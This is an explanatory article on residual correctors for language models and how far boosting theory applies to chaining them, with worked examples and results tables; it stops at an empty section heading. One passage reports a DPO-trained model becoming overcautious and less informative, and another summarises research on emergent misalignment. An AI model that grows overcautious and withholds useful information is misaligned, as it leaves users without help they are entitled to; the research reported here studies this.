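# Stacking residual correctors on language models and what boosting theory predicts

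## What are residual correctors, and what is boosting?

A residual corrector is a model that takes a question and an answer written by another language model (the upstream model), and produces a better version of that answer. Since the result is also an answer, a second corrector can revise it, and a third can revise the second's result. The whole sequence is called a correction chain.

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that combine many crude predictors into an accurate one by training each new predictor to focus on the mistakes of the earlier ones. Its theory dates from around 1990 and includes theorems on how fast the errors fall and how well the combined predictor performs on new data. A correction chain looks a lot like boosting, but it is less clear how much of the theory applies, partly because the theorems concern numbers and votes while many correctors produce text,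 and partly because few people have trained long chains of alignment correctors and measured them.

### Logits, alignment and preference data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Likelier continuations get higher logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, so that token i gets p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where z(i) is its logit. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Logits are convenient to correct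 because a corrector can just add to them. If those four tokens were the whole vocabulary and a corrector added 1 to the logit of "the", exp(z) for "the" would grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. After rescaling, the probability of "the" would rise to 0.57 and that of "all" would fall to 0.28. Some residual correctors adjust logits in this way, and others rewrite the finished text.

A language model can predict the next token well without being useful, because a likely continuation of a question may be another question, or a popular but false answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, note that there are limits to what a model trained only on this objective can do. Alignment training tries to close the gap, usually by making answers more helpful, harmless and honest. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning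 from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict which of several answers people would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers get a higher predicted reward.

Much of this uses preference data. A typical record holds a prompt, two answers and a verdict on which answer is better. The verdict comes from a judge, which may be a person, a reward model or another language model. It only ranks the two answers, without measuring how good either one is or showing what a perfect answer would look like. It can also be wrong. Judges disagree with each other, and a judge may favour an answer for its length or tone, so a model that fits the verdicts perfectly also fits the judge's mistakes and biases.

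The most useful record for a residual corrector is a triple of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. For example, a user might ask how to get limescale and mould off bathroom tiles, and the upstream model might suggest mixing vinegar with bleach, scrubbing, and rinsing with warm water. Vinegar and bleach together release chlorine gas, so the corrected answer keeps the scrubbing and rinsing but uses the vinegar on the limescale first, saves the bleach for the mould on another day after a thorough rinse, and adds a warning never to mix the two. A corrector trained on many such triples learns which parts of an answer to copy and which to change. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on such triples and placed them behind eleven upstream models.

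The term "residual" comes from statistics, where it means the target minus the current prediction. In the tile example, the term is figurative, because the remaining error is one dangerous instruction rather than a numerical difference. Correctors that act on logits are closer to the statistical sense because they add numbers to the logits.

### From weak learners to AdaBoost

Boosting began as a question in the theory of learning. In the framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner sees correctly labelled examples drawn at random from an arbitrary, unknown distribution and must output a rule for labelling new ones. A class of concepts is strongly learnable if some efficient algorithm can, with high probability, push the error of its rule below any chosen level. It is weakly learnable if an efficient algorithm can do slightly better than random guessing. In the late 1980s,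 Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether every weakly learnable class is also strongly learnable. There were decent reasons to think the answer was no. Kearns had argued against the natural method of running the weak algorithm many times and taking a majority vote. He and Valiant had also proved that some functions are weakly but not strongly learnable when the examples always come from the uniform distribution.

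Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that the two notions are equivalent when the distribution is unrestricted. His proof combines three runs of the weak algorithm. The first run produces a rule, h1. The second run uses examples selected so that h1 is right exactly half the time. For each example, a coin toss decides whether to wait for one that h1 gets right or one that it gets wrong. Since h1 does no better than chance on these examples, the second run must find something that h1 missed, and it produces h2. The third run uses only examples where h1 and h2 disagree, and it produces h3. The final rule is the majority vote of the three.

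If each of the three rules has error at most α on its own stream, the vote has error at most 3α² − 2α³. An error of 40% therefore falls to at most 35.2%. Treating the improved procedure as the new weak algorithm and applying the recipe four more times lowers the bound to 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1% and then 2.8%. These five levels take up to 3⁵ = 243 runs of the weak algorithm. This all assumes that the weak algorithm keeps its small advantage on every stream it meets, including the unusual ones that the recipe constructs.

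A weak learner is an algorithm that, for any weighting of the training examples, returns a rule with weighted error at most 1/2 − γ, for some γ greater than zero, called the edge. A rule that gets 55% of the weighted examples right has an edge of 0.05. Yoav Freund soon found a much more efficient boosting procedure than Schapire's, but it required knowing γ in advance, which nobody does in practice. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, removed this requirement with AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", which measures the error of each new rule and adjusts to it.

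With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, AdaBoost runs as follows:

1. Give each of the N training examples the same weight, 1/N.
2. Run the weak learner on the weighted examples and obtain a rule h(t), which labels every example +1 or −1.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that h(t) gets wrong. The sum is its error ε(t), and its edge is γ(t) = 1/2 − ε(t).
4. Give the rule a voting weight α(t) = ½ ln((1 − ε(t)) / ε(t)). The smaller the error, the larger the vote.
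5. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by exp(α(t)) and of each correctly classified one by exp(−α(t)), then rescale so that the weights again sum to 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 for T rounds. The final prediction is the sign of the weighted vote Σ α(t)h(t)(x).

*The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) uses spam filtering as an example, where a typical crude rule is that an email is spam if it contains the phrase "buy now". If a rule of this type mislabels three of the ten emails in a training set, its error is 0.3, its edge is 0.2 and its voting weight is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. After step 5, each of the three mislabelled emails weighs 1/6 and each of the other seven weighs 1/14. The three now have half of the total weight, so the same rule has an error of exactly 1/2 on the new weights. The 1990 proof achieves the same effect with a coin instead of reweighting.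 The next rule has to get its edge from other information, perhaps the sender's address. As long as each new rule has an edge above some fixed minimum, the error of the vote on the training set shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

### Gradient boosting and shrinkage

AdaBoost keeps the labels fixed and changes the weights. Gradient boosting does something that looks more like correction: it changes the target. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out the general method. For predicting a number under squared error, it takes this form:

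1. Start with a constant prediction, the average of the training targets.
2. For every training example compute the residual, the target minus the current prediction.
3. Train a simple model, usually a small decision tree, to predict the residuals from the inputs.
4. Add a fraction ν of this model's output to the current prediction, where ν is greater than 0 and at most 1.
5. Return to step 2 with the new prediction.

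Each new model therefore trains on what the sum of all previous models still gets wrong, and the earlier models stay unchanged. For other measures of error, each new model fits the negative gradient of the loss instead of the residual. The negative gradient is the direction in which a small change in the predictions would reduce the loss fastest, and with squared error it is the residual itself. Schapire explains that AdaBoost is also a kind of steepest descent, on a loss that grows exponentially as the vote moves towards the wrong side, and that its weights on the examples follow from this loss.

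Shrinkage means using a fraction ν below 1 in step 4. Suppose the target is 10 and the first prediction is 6, so the residual is 4. A corrector trained on residuals predicts 3 for this example. With full addition (ν = 1), the new prediction is 6 + 3 = 9 and the residual drops to 1. With ν = 0.1, the new prediction is 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.3 and the residual is still 3.7. If every later corrector also predicted three quarters of the current residual, reducing the residual to 1 or less would take 18 rounds with ν = 0.1, compared with one round with full addition.

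No single corrector is fully reliable, so adding only a tenth of each correction leaves room for later correctors to offset its errors. Friedman used this setting, ν = 0.1, throughout the main simulation studies and found that smaller steps generally gave better predictions on fresh data but required more rounds. It was unclear at the time why shrinking every step helped so much, and Friedman called it a mystery.

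At least one paper has applied this recipe directly to language models. *BoostLLM* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained small add-on modules for a language model one after another to classify rows of tables. Each new module adds a fraction of its logits to the frozen total from earlier rounds, and the training loss applies to the sum, so the new module has to make up for what the earlier ones lack. With 128 training examples and a model of four billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning reached an average precision (a measure of how well the model ranks the right class, out of 100) of 74.8. Five modules trained independently, with their outputs averaged, reached 76.1. Training in sequence on the residuals reached 78.8, and the full method, which also feeds in hints from decision trees, reached 79.7. The gain over the five independent modules suggests that the improvement comes from correcting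 in sequence and not merely from having more parameters. However, this task has a fixed list of classes and a correct label for each row, and alignment has neither.

### What could happen as the chain grows

Boosting theory allows three outcomes as more correctors are added. The first is that the corrections may compound. In the regression example, when each correction is added in full, a corrector that always recovers three quarters of the residual reduces it from 4 to 1, then to 0.25, then to about 0.06, so every corrector is worth adding. For AdaBoost, a theorem guarantees something comparable on the training data, provided that the edge persists. For a chain of correctors on a language model, compounding is only an analogy until someone measures it.

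The corrections may instead saturate, with the first one or two helping and the judge's scores barely changing after that. There is reason to expect this even in boosting, where Freund and Schapire anticipated that the weak learner's error would rise as the weights drift further from the original distribution, because the examples that still have high weights are the ones earlier rules got wrong. When a new rule's edge over random guessing reaches zero, AdaBoost gives it a vote of zero, so it does no harm. A corrector that rewrites text has no such vote. Its version replaces the previous one whether or not it is better, so a late corrector with nothing left to repair can still spoil a good answer.

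The later correctors may instead fit noise, meaning they learn random quirks of the training data. Suppose the 10 in the example was a recording error and the true value is 8. The first full correction moves the prediction from 6 to 9, which is closer to the true value but overshoots it. The second corrector, fitted to the remaining residual of 1, moves the prediction to 9.75. This reduces the error on the training data from 1 to 0.25 but increases the error against the true value from 1 to 1.75.

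## How does a single corrector work, and how much does it improve a model?

Aligner dates from 2024, and the models it corrected, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and the Llama 2 family, are now several generations old. It is still a good starting point because Ji and colleagues described the training in detail and reported results for every upstream model, including cases where the corrector did harm.

### How Aligner learns to edit

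For the training data, Ji and colleagues gathered 27,000 questions and collected answers from open models such as Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-33B and Llama2-13B-Chat. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrected answers, human annotators about 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat about 7%. Ji and colleagues prompted both language models to change as little as possible. Answers that already met the standard stayed unchanged, so some of the 50,000 triples train the corrector to leave an answer alone.

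The corrector has 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters. Training minimises the average over all triples of

−log μ(corrected | original, question),

where μ is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer after reading the question and the original. Supervised fine-tuning has the same loss without the original answer in the input, and switching from one to the other takes a change to one line of code.

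A short argument connects this loss to the behaviour of the whole system. Let π be the upstream model and π′ the upstream model with the corrector behind it. The upstream model could write many different answers, and the corrector might turn any of them into the corrected one, so

π′(corrected | question) = Σ μ(corrected | answer, question) × π(answer | question),

with the sum running over all possible answers. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for the original answer in the training data. If the upstream model writes that original with probability 0.01 and the corrector turns it into the corrected answer with probability 0.3, the system produces the corrected answer with probability at least 0.003. Taking negative logarithms gives

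−log π′(corrected | question) ≤ −log μ(corrected | original, question) − log π(original | question).

The last term does not depend on the corrector. Lowering the corrector's loss therefore lowers a ceiling on the loss of the whole system.

The ceiling can be very high, though, because any particular long answer has a tiny probability, which is probably smaller still under a model that did not write it. GPT-4 wrote none of the original answers, so we can learn almost nothing from the bound about Aligner's effect on GPT-4. The bound also concerns the probability of the reference corrections, not their quality. Experiments are needed to find out whether one corrector works behind many models.

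Before the main training, Ji and colleagues warmed up the corrector by training it to copy the original answer. They tried warm-up sets of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data. The warm-up produced a better corrector, and the benefit was largest from about 10,000 examples upwards, though they found it hard to determine the best share. A corrector that already copies the answer only has to learn when to change it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, used a similar starting point on a newer reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their add-on module initially passes its input through unchanged, and after training the user can blend its effect into the logits in any proportion. The resulting model could produce either short or long reasoning.

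Aligner also seems to represent internally how much to change. Ji and colleagues recorded the activations (the numbers passing between layers) of a 7-billion-parameter corrector on copied text and on corrected text, and found the main direction in which the two sets differed. They then added multiples of this direction to the activations as the corrector wrote. The number of edits, divided by the length of the original answer, rose almost linearly with the multiple (R² was about 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect line). At one end of the range, the corrector copied the answer, and at the other it rewrote far more than usual. This is not equivalent to shrinkage, because the direction scales the amount of rewriting, and half as much rewriting need not remove half of the problem.

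### Results on eleven upstream models

In the main evaluation, GPT-4 and human annotators compared each upstream answer with Aligner's corrected version. The score is the corrected version's wins minus its losses, divided by all comparisons, including ties. The published scores are not enough to calculate the repair rate or the damage rate. A score of +20% could mean 60 wins and 40 losses out of 100, with many answers spoiled by the corrector, or 20 wins and 80 ties, with none spoiled.

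The test prompts came from five datasets. Empathetic Dialogue contains emotional messages, and DialogSum, which Ji and colleagues use to test reasoning, contains conversations to summarise. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA supplied 700 prompts each, many of them requests for harmful help, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. These are the scores of Aligner-7B behind six of the eleven models, in percent:

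| Upstream model | Empathy | Reasoning | TruthfulQA | BeaverTails, helpful | HarmfulQA, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | 6.2 | −1.2 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 28.0 |
| Claude 2 | 90.4 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | 99.4 | 78.7 | 11.8 | 34.9 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 70.7 |
| Vicuna-33B | 89.3 | 58.5 | 3.2 | 51.0 | −1.0 | 55.9 | 33.6 |
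| Llama2-7B-Chat | 95.6 | 98.8 | 1.5 | 19.9 | −5.7 | 7.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 95.0 | 70.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | −6.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 82.5 | 55.2 | 4.0 | 27.6 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 26.4 |

Ji and colleagues give two different figures for Aligner-7B's average gain in helpfulness. The 68.9% in the abstract is the average of the empathy and reasoning columns, while the 21.9% in the main text is the average of the two helpfulness columns, for BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. For ordinary alignment work, 21.9% is the better guide, because much of the larger figure comes from tone. In one example, a parent has caught a daughter watching forbidden videos. Alpaca-7B answers in one sentence that the parent should take the tablet away. A judge looking for empathy will nearly always prefer Aligner's version, which acknowledges the parent's anger and suggests a conversation about rules.

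Llama2-70B-Chat had already gone through extensive safety training, and Aligner-7B made it barely more harmless and, on HarmfulQA, 6.6% less helpful. With 700 comparisons, the standard error is about four points if there are no ties, so this loss alone is not conclusive. But Aligner-2B scored +21.3% on the same test and Aligner-13B +6.3%. The 28-point gap between the 2B and 7B versions is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. A corrector's value evidently depends a lot on how its particular training turned out, and size does not predict it well. GPT-4's −1.2% on TruthfulQA, in contrast, is well within the noise, and the other two Aligner sizes also barely changed that score.

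Two features of the evaluation may have inflated Aligner's measured gains. First, GPT-4 wrote many of the corrections in the training data and also judged the results, so the corrector may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Ji and colleagues also had people judge Aligner-2B, and their judgments mostly agreed with GPT-4's. When Aligner-2B corrected Alpaca-7B's answers, for example, the gain in harmlessness was 65.3% according to GPT-4 and 62.2% according to people. Second, correction lengthened some models' answers, and judges may favor longer answers. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in average length, from 26 to 90, and GPT-4's grew by 60%. But length cannot explain all of the gains, because Alpaca-7B's answers stayed the same length and those of the Llama2-Chat models became about a quarter shorter.

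When Ji and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers, its helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% when Aligner-7B corrected them. Aligner-7B improved harmlessness more, by 26.9% compared with 15.3% for self-correction.

### Corrected answers as training data

Ji and colleagues also used Aligner in three rounds, starting with Alpaca2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with basic instruction training. In each round, an Aligner corrected the model's answers, and they fine-tuned the model on preference pairs, each made of an answer and its correction. The next round began with the fine-tuned model and a new Aligner. Helpfulness rose in every round, and safety also improved. Three rounds of ordinary preference training raised helpfulness but left the answers unsafe.

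Here, retraining builds each round of corrections into the upstream model's weights, so no corrector needs to run afterwards. In a stack, the upstream model stays fixed and the correctors run at run time. Training can also average out a corrector's occasional mistakes over thousands of examples, while a mistake in a stack goes straight into the answer. The three rounds therefore show that corrections can accumulate through retraining, which is weaker evidence about stacking.

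Retraining does not always work so well either. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on answers that Aligner-7B had corrected. Supervised fine-tuning made it 14.0% more helpful and 63.7% more harmless. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training on preference pairs, made it 57.1% more harmless but 51.3% less helpful, because the model became too cautious and its answers contained less information.

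*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) supports using corrections as training data. Its experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Correcting a quarter of the harmful examples before fine-tuning reduced this misalignment more than deleting the same examples. The result held for a second base model and for bad financial advice. A short round of training on corrections also helped repair a model that was already misaligned.

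### Correcting while the model writes

Aligner corrects an answer only once it is complete. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects one sentence at a time instead. The upstream model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the upstream model continues from the corrected version. An early mistake is therefore less likely to affect later sentences, and the upstream model still does most of the reasoning.

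Lou and colleagues report that a two-billion-parameter corrector improved Llama2-70B-Chat by 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, scored as for Aligner. Both figures come from round seven, where a round means one more corrected sentence. Results varied widely between rounds, and no round was best on both measures. The helpfulness gain peaked at 76.1% in round three and fell to 9.9% by round ten, which Lou and colleagues attribute to answers becoming too wordy. The change in harmlessness was negative in six of the seven rounds before round seven, reaching −32.7%, and they attribute some of the swings to unstable evaluation.

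The results on mathematics are steadier. A corrector with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 percentage points, and one with 70 billion parameters raised it by about 3.6 points after 15 corrected sentences. The corrector's size made more difference for the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct, which gained 11.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter corrector and 6.1 points with a 2-billion-parameter one.

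*Transformer Copilot* (Zou, Ban and colleagues, 2025) corrects a language model's probabilities at each token. During fine-tuning, a "mistake log" records the model's inputs, internal activations and error on every token. The error is a residual in the statistical sense, p − p̂, where p̂ is the model's probability for each token in the vocabulary and p is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. A second model, often a smaller one, learns to predict this error. During generation, the corrected probabilities are p̂ + λf, where f is the predicted error and λ is usually 1. If the language model gives the right token a probability of 0.6, the error is 0.4, and with λ = 1 a corrector that predicts 0.3 raises the probability to 0.9.

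Zou and colleagues proved that such a corrector can help even if it is less accurate than the upstream model. Write e for the upstream model's error on a token. After correction, the expected squared error is

E[e²] − 2λE[ef] + λ²E[f²].

If the predicted error tends to have the right sign, E[ef] is positive, and for small λ the middle term outweighs the last one. The theorem's condition guarantees this by requiring just that the corrector's average prediction be closer to the true error, in mean square, than zero is. However, the theorem applies only to λ below some unknown threshold, and λ = 1 may be above it.

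On ten commonsense and arithmetic benchmarks, relative gains in accuracy ranged from 2.0% to 34.5%. The largest gain was for a very small model, FLAN-T5-small, whose arithmetic accuracy rose from 11.3% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-7B is a more useful example. A three-billion-parameter corrector raised its commonsense accuracy from 83.4% to 88.2% and its arithmetic accuracy from 78.1% to 81.7%. These results are slightly better than those of Qwen2.5-14B, which has more parameters than the model and corrector combined. All of these tasks have right answers, as BoostLLM's did, so the log contains true errors.

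*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents the Residual Alignment Model, which multiplies the upstream model's probability for each possible next word by the corrector's. Suppose the upstream model is recommending a cleaner for bathroom tiles and gives "bleach" a probability of 0.6, "water" 0.3 and "soap" 0.1, while the corrector gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.06, 0.18 and 0.03, which rescale to 0.22 for "bleach", 0.67 for "water" and 0.11 for "soap". Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding logits, so the two models must share a vocabulary, which rules out most pairings across model families. In training, the corrector learns to give high probability to good answers and somewhat lower probability to answers the upstream model would write anyway. The system ignores the corrector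 wherever its probabilities differ too much from the upstream model's, as a safeguard for small correctors.

Liu and colleagues also trained Aligner-style rewriting correctors for comparison. The correctors had one billion parameters for Llama-3.1-8B and three billion for Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives length-adjusted win rates in percent, with GPT-4 as judge. The opponent is an older GPT-4 model on general instructions and the dataset's preferred answer on the other two tests.

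| Test and upstream model | Upstream alone | With rewriting corrector | With Residual Alignment Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-14B | 17.5 | 9.3 | 17.9 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 | 55.3 | 72.2 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen2.5-14B | 74.5 | 60.1 | 75.4 |
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 70.1 | 79.9 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 62.3 | 74.8 |

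The token-level corrector improved the results in every row, though some gains were tiny. The rewriting corrector made every row worse, which is hard to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' results unless correcting is sometimes harder than it seems.

### Is correcting easier than answering?

The case for small correctors rests on the idea that fixing an answer takes less ability than writing one. *Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) models an answer as the sum of its content and its style. Content is hard to learn because it requires a lot of knowledge, while a shift in style, such as towards politeness, is simple. A corrector is given the content, so it only has to learn the shift. In a simulation, 500 examples were enough to learn the shift but too few to learn the whole function, content included. Because the simulation assumes that the shift is simple, it cannot show that real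 corrections are simple.

Experiments with real models by Ngweta and colleagues suggest that how much a corrector helps depends on the flaw it targets. They trained separate correctors for ethics, helpfulness and factual accuracy, and had GPT-4 compare the corrected answers with the originals. On answers from Llama-2-70B, an ethics corrector built on GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, won 63% of comparisons, but the factual one won only 44%, so on balance it made the answers worse. Correctors built on Phi-2, a stronger small model, won 76% and 52%. Ngweta and colleagues say that correcting invented facts may need more powerful correctors. A corrector can recognize a rude or dangerous sentence from the answer alone, but it needs to know the correct date to recognize a wrong one.

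Aligner shows the same pattern. Aligner-7B improved Llama2-7B-Chat's mathematics results by 12.8%, but GPT-4's by only 0.11%. Presumably a model with seven billion parameters could not find GPT-4's remaining mistakes. But the same corrector made GPT-4 over 25% more harmless on both safety tests, often by adding explanations and warnings to curt refusals.

A rewriting corrector is further handicapped by having to reproduce every part of the answer that was already good. If it copied each token correctly with probability 99.9%, and slips were independent, it would copy a 300-token answer without error 74% of the time. At 99%, it would do so 5% of the time. Most slips are harmless, but the final text comes entirely from the smaller model. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a lightly prepared Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 7.7%, and a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model had 1.4%. When a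 one-billion-parameter corrector rewrote the larger model's answers, the win rate was 2.5%, much closer to the small model's. Liu and colleagues observed repetitive text and poor use of long contexts. They also point to a mismatch on the preference data, where the corrector received rejected answers in training but the upstream model's answers, many of them good, at run time.

This comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and their rewriting correctors were mostly smaller than Aligner. The result also depends a little on the judge. On one summarisation test, the rewriting corrector raised Qwen2.5-14B's win rate from 58.6% to 61.8% according to a Qwen judge, but lowered it from 66.9% to 56.5% according to GPT-4. Still, correcting seems easier when the flaw is visible in the text and the corrector can copy the rest reliably. When the upstream model is much stronger, a small corrector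 lacks the knowledge to find the remaining errors, and a rewriting one may also be unable to preserve what is good.

Outside information can supply some of the missing knowledge. *FAITH* (2026) trains a corrector that reads retrieved documents. It describes cases where the documents contained the right answer or useful hints, and cases of "misleading override", where a retrieved passage was wrong and the corrector replaced a correct answer with a false one. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested GPT-4o with correction methods that rely on external help. These methods use prompts rather than a trained corrector, and their effects varied widely. On one task a method raised the score from 77.0 to 94.1, and on another a method lowered it from 22.5 to 19.5.

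### Deciding whether to correct at all

Since a corrector can make good answers worse, some systems first check whether an answer needs correcting. Ngweta and colleagues trained small classifiers, called inspectors, that score an answer for ethics, helpfulness and accuracy, and a corrector runs only if its score is below 0.5. The newer *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, trained with IBM's Granite 3.3 models, that sorts answers into six types of harm, such as violence or social bias, and activates a matching corrector. If the router finds no harm, the original answer stands. The router and correctors are small add-ons to the upstream model, so the correctors can use all of its knowledge. The router's F1 score, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, was above 80% but not perfect,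 so some harmful answers still get through and others go to the wrong corrector.

None of these newer papers applies a trained corrector to the output of a leading 2026 model. The GPT-4 results suggest that a corrector might still improve tone and the handling of refusals, but do little for mathematics or factual accuracy, though this is a guess based on old models.

Ngweta and colleagues also simulated repeatedly correcting the same answer with two correctors that had different aims. Each step applied the corrector whose inspector score was lower. When the aims were independent, two corrections were enough. When they overlapped, one correction was enough to pass both inspectors. When they conflicted, each correction undid part of the other, and the answer still failed after five steps. With real correctors applied to Llama-2-70B's answers, the aims overlapped, and most of the improvement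 came from the first correction.

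## Is a chain of correctors a form of boosting?

Whether a chain of correctors is a form of boosting depends on how the corrections combine. A chain can meet all of boosting's requirements if its correctors add to logits or reweight whole answers. A chain of rewriting correctors such as Aligner does not qualify, because each new text replaces the previous one. The classic boosting theorems therefore do not directly cover a stack of rewriters, however well they are trained, although a lesser-known result for neural networks comes closer.

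### What boosting requires

Bühlmann and Hothorn (2007), in *Boosting Algorithms*, describe boosting as a scheme whose final prediction is a weighted sum, with the data for each round depending on how the previous round went. This comes down to three requirements:

- **Addition:** the outputs are numbers or votes, so a sum of them is again a prediction.
- **Training on the remaining error:** each learner fits what the sum so far still gets wrong.
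- **Weights:** each learner has its own weight in the sum, such as AdaBoost's α(t) or the step length ν in gradient boosting.

Together these limit the damage any one learner can do. Suppose five rules have voting weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last rule is wrong about an email that the other four classify correctly. The correct label wins the vote 1.4 to 0.2, so the mistake doesn't change the result.

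### Chains that rewrite text

With one corrector, the probability of a final answer is a sum over everything the upstream model might have written. A second corrector adds another layer to the sum:

π″(final | question) = Σ Σ μ₂(final | revised, question) × μ₁(revised | answer, question) × π(answer | question),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two correctors and the sums run over all original and all revised answers. This is composition: the output of one model is the input of the next.

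Suppose the second corrector ignores the revised answer and writes its own. Then μ₂ does not depend on the revised answer, the other two factors sum to 1, and the formula reduces to μ₂(final | question), so the upstream model and the first corrector have no influence. This is an extreme case, since real rewriters copy most of what they receive, but milder versions are easy to imagine. In the bathroom example, the first corrector might add a warning never to mix vinegar and bleach, and a second one that tends to shorten answers might cut it, with no vote to restore it.

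Aligner also fails the requirement about training. Ji and colleagues trained it once, for use behind any upstream model, on answers that no corrector had touched. A second copy of Aligner has therefore not learned to fix the errors the first tends to leave. Developers could fix this by running the first corrector on the training questions, collecting corrections of its output and training a new corrector on those. But they would still have no way to add the two correctors' outputs. There is also no natural way to give a rewriter a weight of 0.1, since no sentence lies a tenth of the way from "mix them" to "never mix them". A router that decides whether to run a corrector effectively gives it a weight of 0 or 1.

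### Chains that add logits

If the upstream model produces logits z, and two correctors produce f₁ and f₂, the total z + ν₁f₁ + ν₂f₂ is also a set of logits. If the first corrector wrongly adds 2 to the logit of some token, the second can undo the mistake by subtracting 2.

A corrector does gradient boosting in the full sense if it fits the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the logits and adds a fraction of its output to the logits. The usual training loss for a language model is −log p̂, where p̂ is the probability of the right token. Its negative gradient is p − p̂, the same error that Transformer Copilot records in its mistake log for each token in the vocabulary. If "all" is the right token in the earlier example, where its probability was 0.44, the next corrector's targets are 0.56 for "all", −0.33 for "the", −0.15 for "your" and −0.08 for "that". BoostLLM's modules come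 close to gradient boosting, since each one trains on the loss of the running total.

The theory covers predictions of the next token after text from the training data, but in use the model continues text that it wrote. Once the model samples a bad token, that token stays in the context for everything that follows, and later corrections to the logits cannot remove it. A chain that predicts the next token very well could therefore still go wrong over a long answer.

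### Chains that reweight whole outputs

An older approach avoids this problem by scoring complete texts. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, kept a language model fixed and multiplied its probability for each text by a correction factor:

P(text) = P_LM(text) × exp(−E(text)) / Z.

Here P_LM is the language model's probability, E is the energy, a number that a second network computes from the whole text, and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Lower energy makes a text more likely. Taking logarithms gives log P = log P_LM − E − log Z, so the correction is again additive, and more energy functions could be added to the sum.

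Deng and colleagues trained the energy function as a classifier that separates human text from samples of the language model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible energy satisfies −E = log P_data − log P_LM, where P_data and P_LM are the probabilities of the text in human writing and under the language model. This difference is a statistical residual, measured in log-probabilities. To extend the chain, one would train the next energy function on samples from the corrected model. Deng and colleagues trained only one corrector, so any claim about longer chains is extrapolation.

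Calculating Z would mean summing over every possible text, so the system instead draws many texts from the language model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−E). Suppose it has drawn three answers to the cleaning question: a careful one with energy −1, a vague one with energy 0 and a dangerous one with energy 2. Their values of exp(−E) are 2.72, 1 and 0.14, so it picks the careful answer 71% of the time, the vague one 26% and the dangerous one 4%.

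The experiments also tested a chain that adds logits, which allows a direct comparison. In both cases the second network had 203 million parameters and nearly the same design. The table gives perplexity on unseen text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The figures for energy functions are estimates.

| System | News, 12-layer model | News, 24-layer model | Books, 12-layer model | Books, 24-layer model |
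|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17.57 | 14.89 | 18.29 | 18.14 |
| With added logits | 16.17 | 14.89 | 17.85 | 18.17 |
| With energy function | 15.6 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 17.5 |
| One larger model | 15.74 | 13.92 | 16.99 | 18.24 |

Adding logits helped the 12-layer model but not the 24-layer one. So a chain can have the right form for boosting and still not improve, because the new learner has no edge. The energy function still helped, perhaps because some errors are only visible in the finished text. However, it mostly matched a single larger model with about as many total parameters. Human readers preferred the corrected continuations to the 12-layer model's in only 53% of cases, which could be chance. A larger energy function, built on a network already trained extensively on other text, raised this to 59%.

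Reweighting can only choose among texts that the upstream model produces. Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each prompt in the human evaluation, and they warn that the method would be hopelessly inefficient with a poor language model. A rewriter can produce an answer that the upstream model would never have written, but it can also discard a good one.

### Composition and residual fitting in numbers

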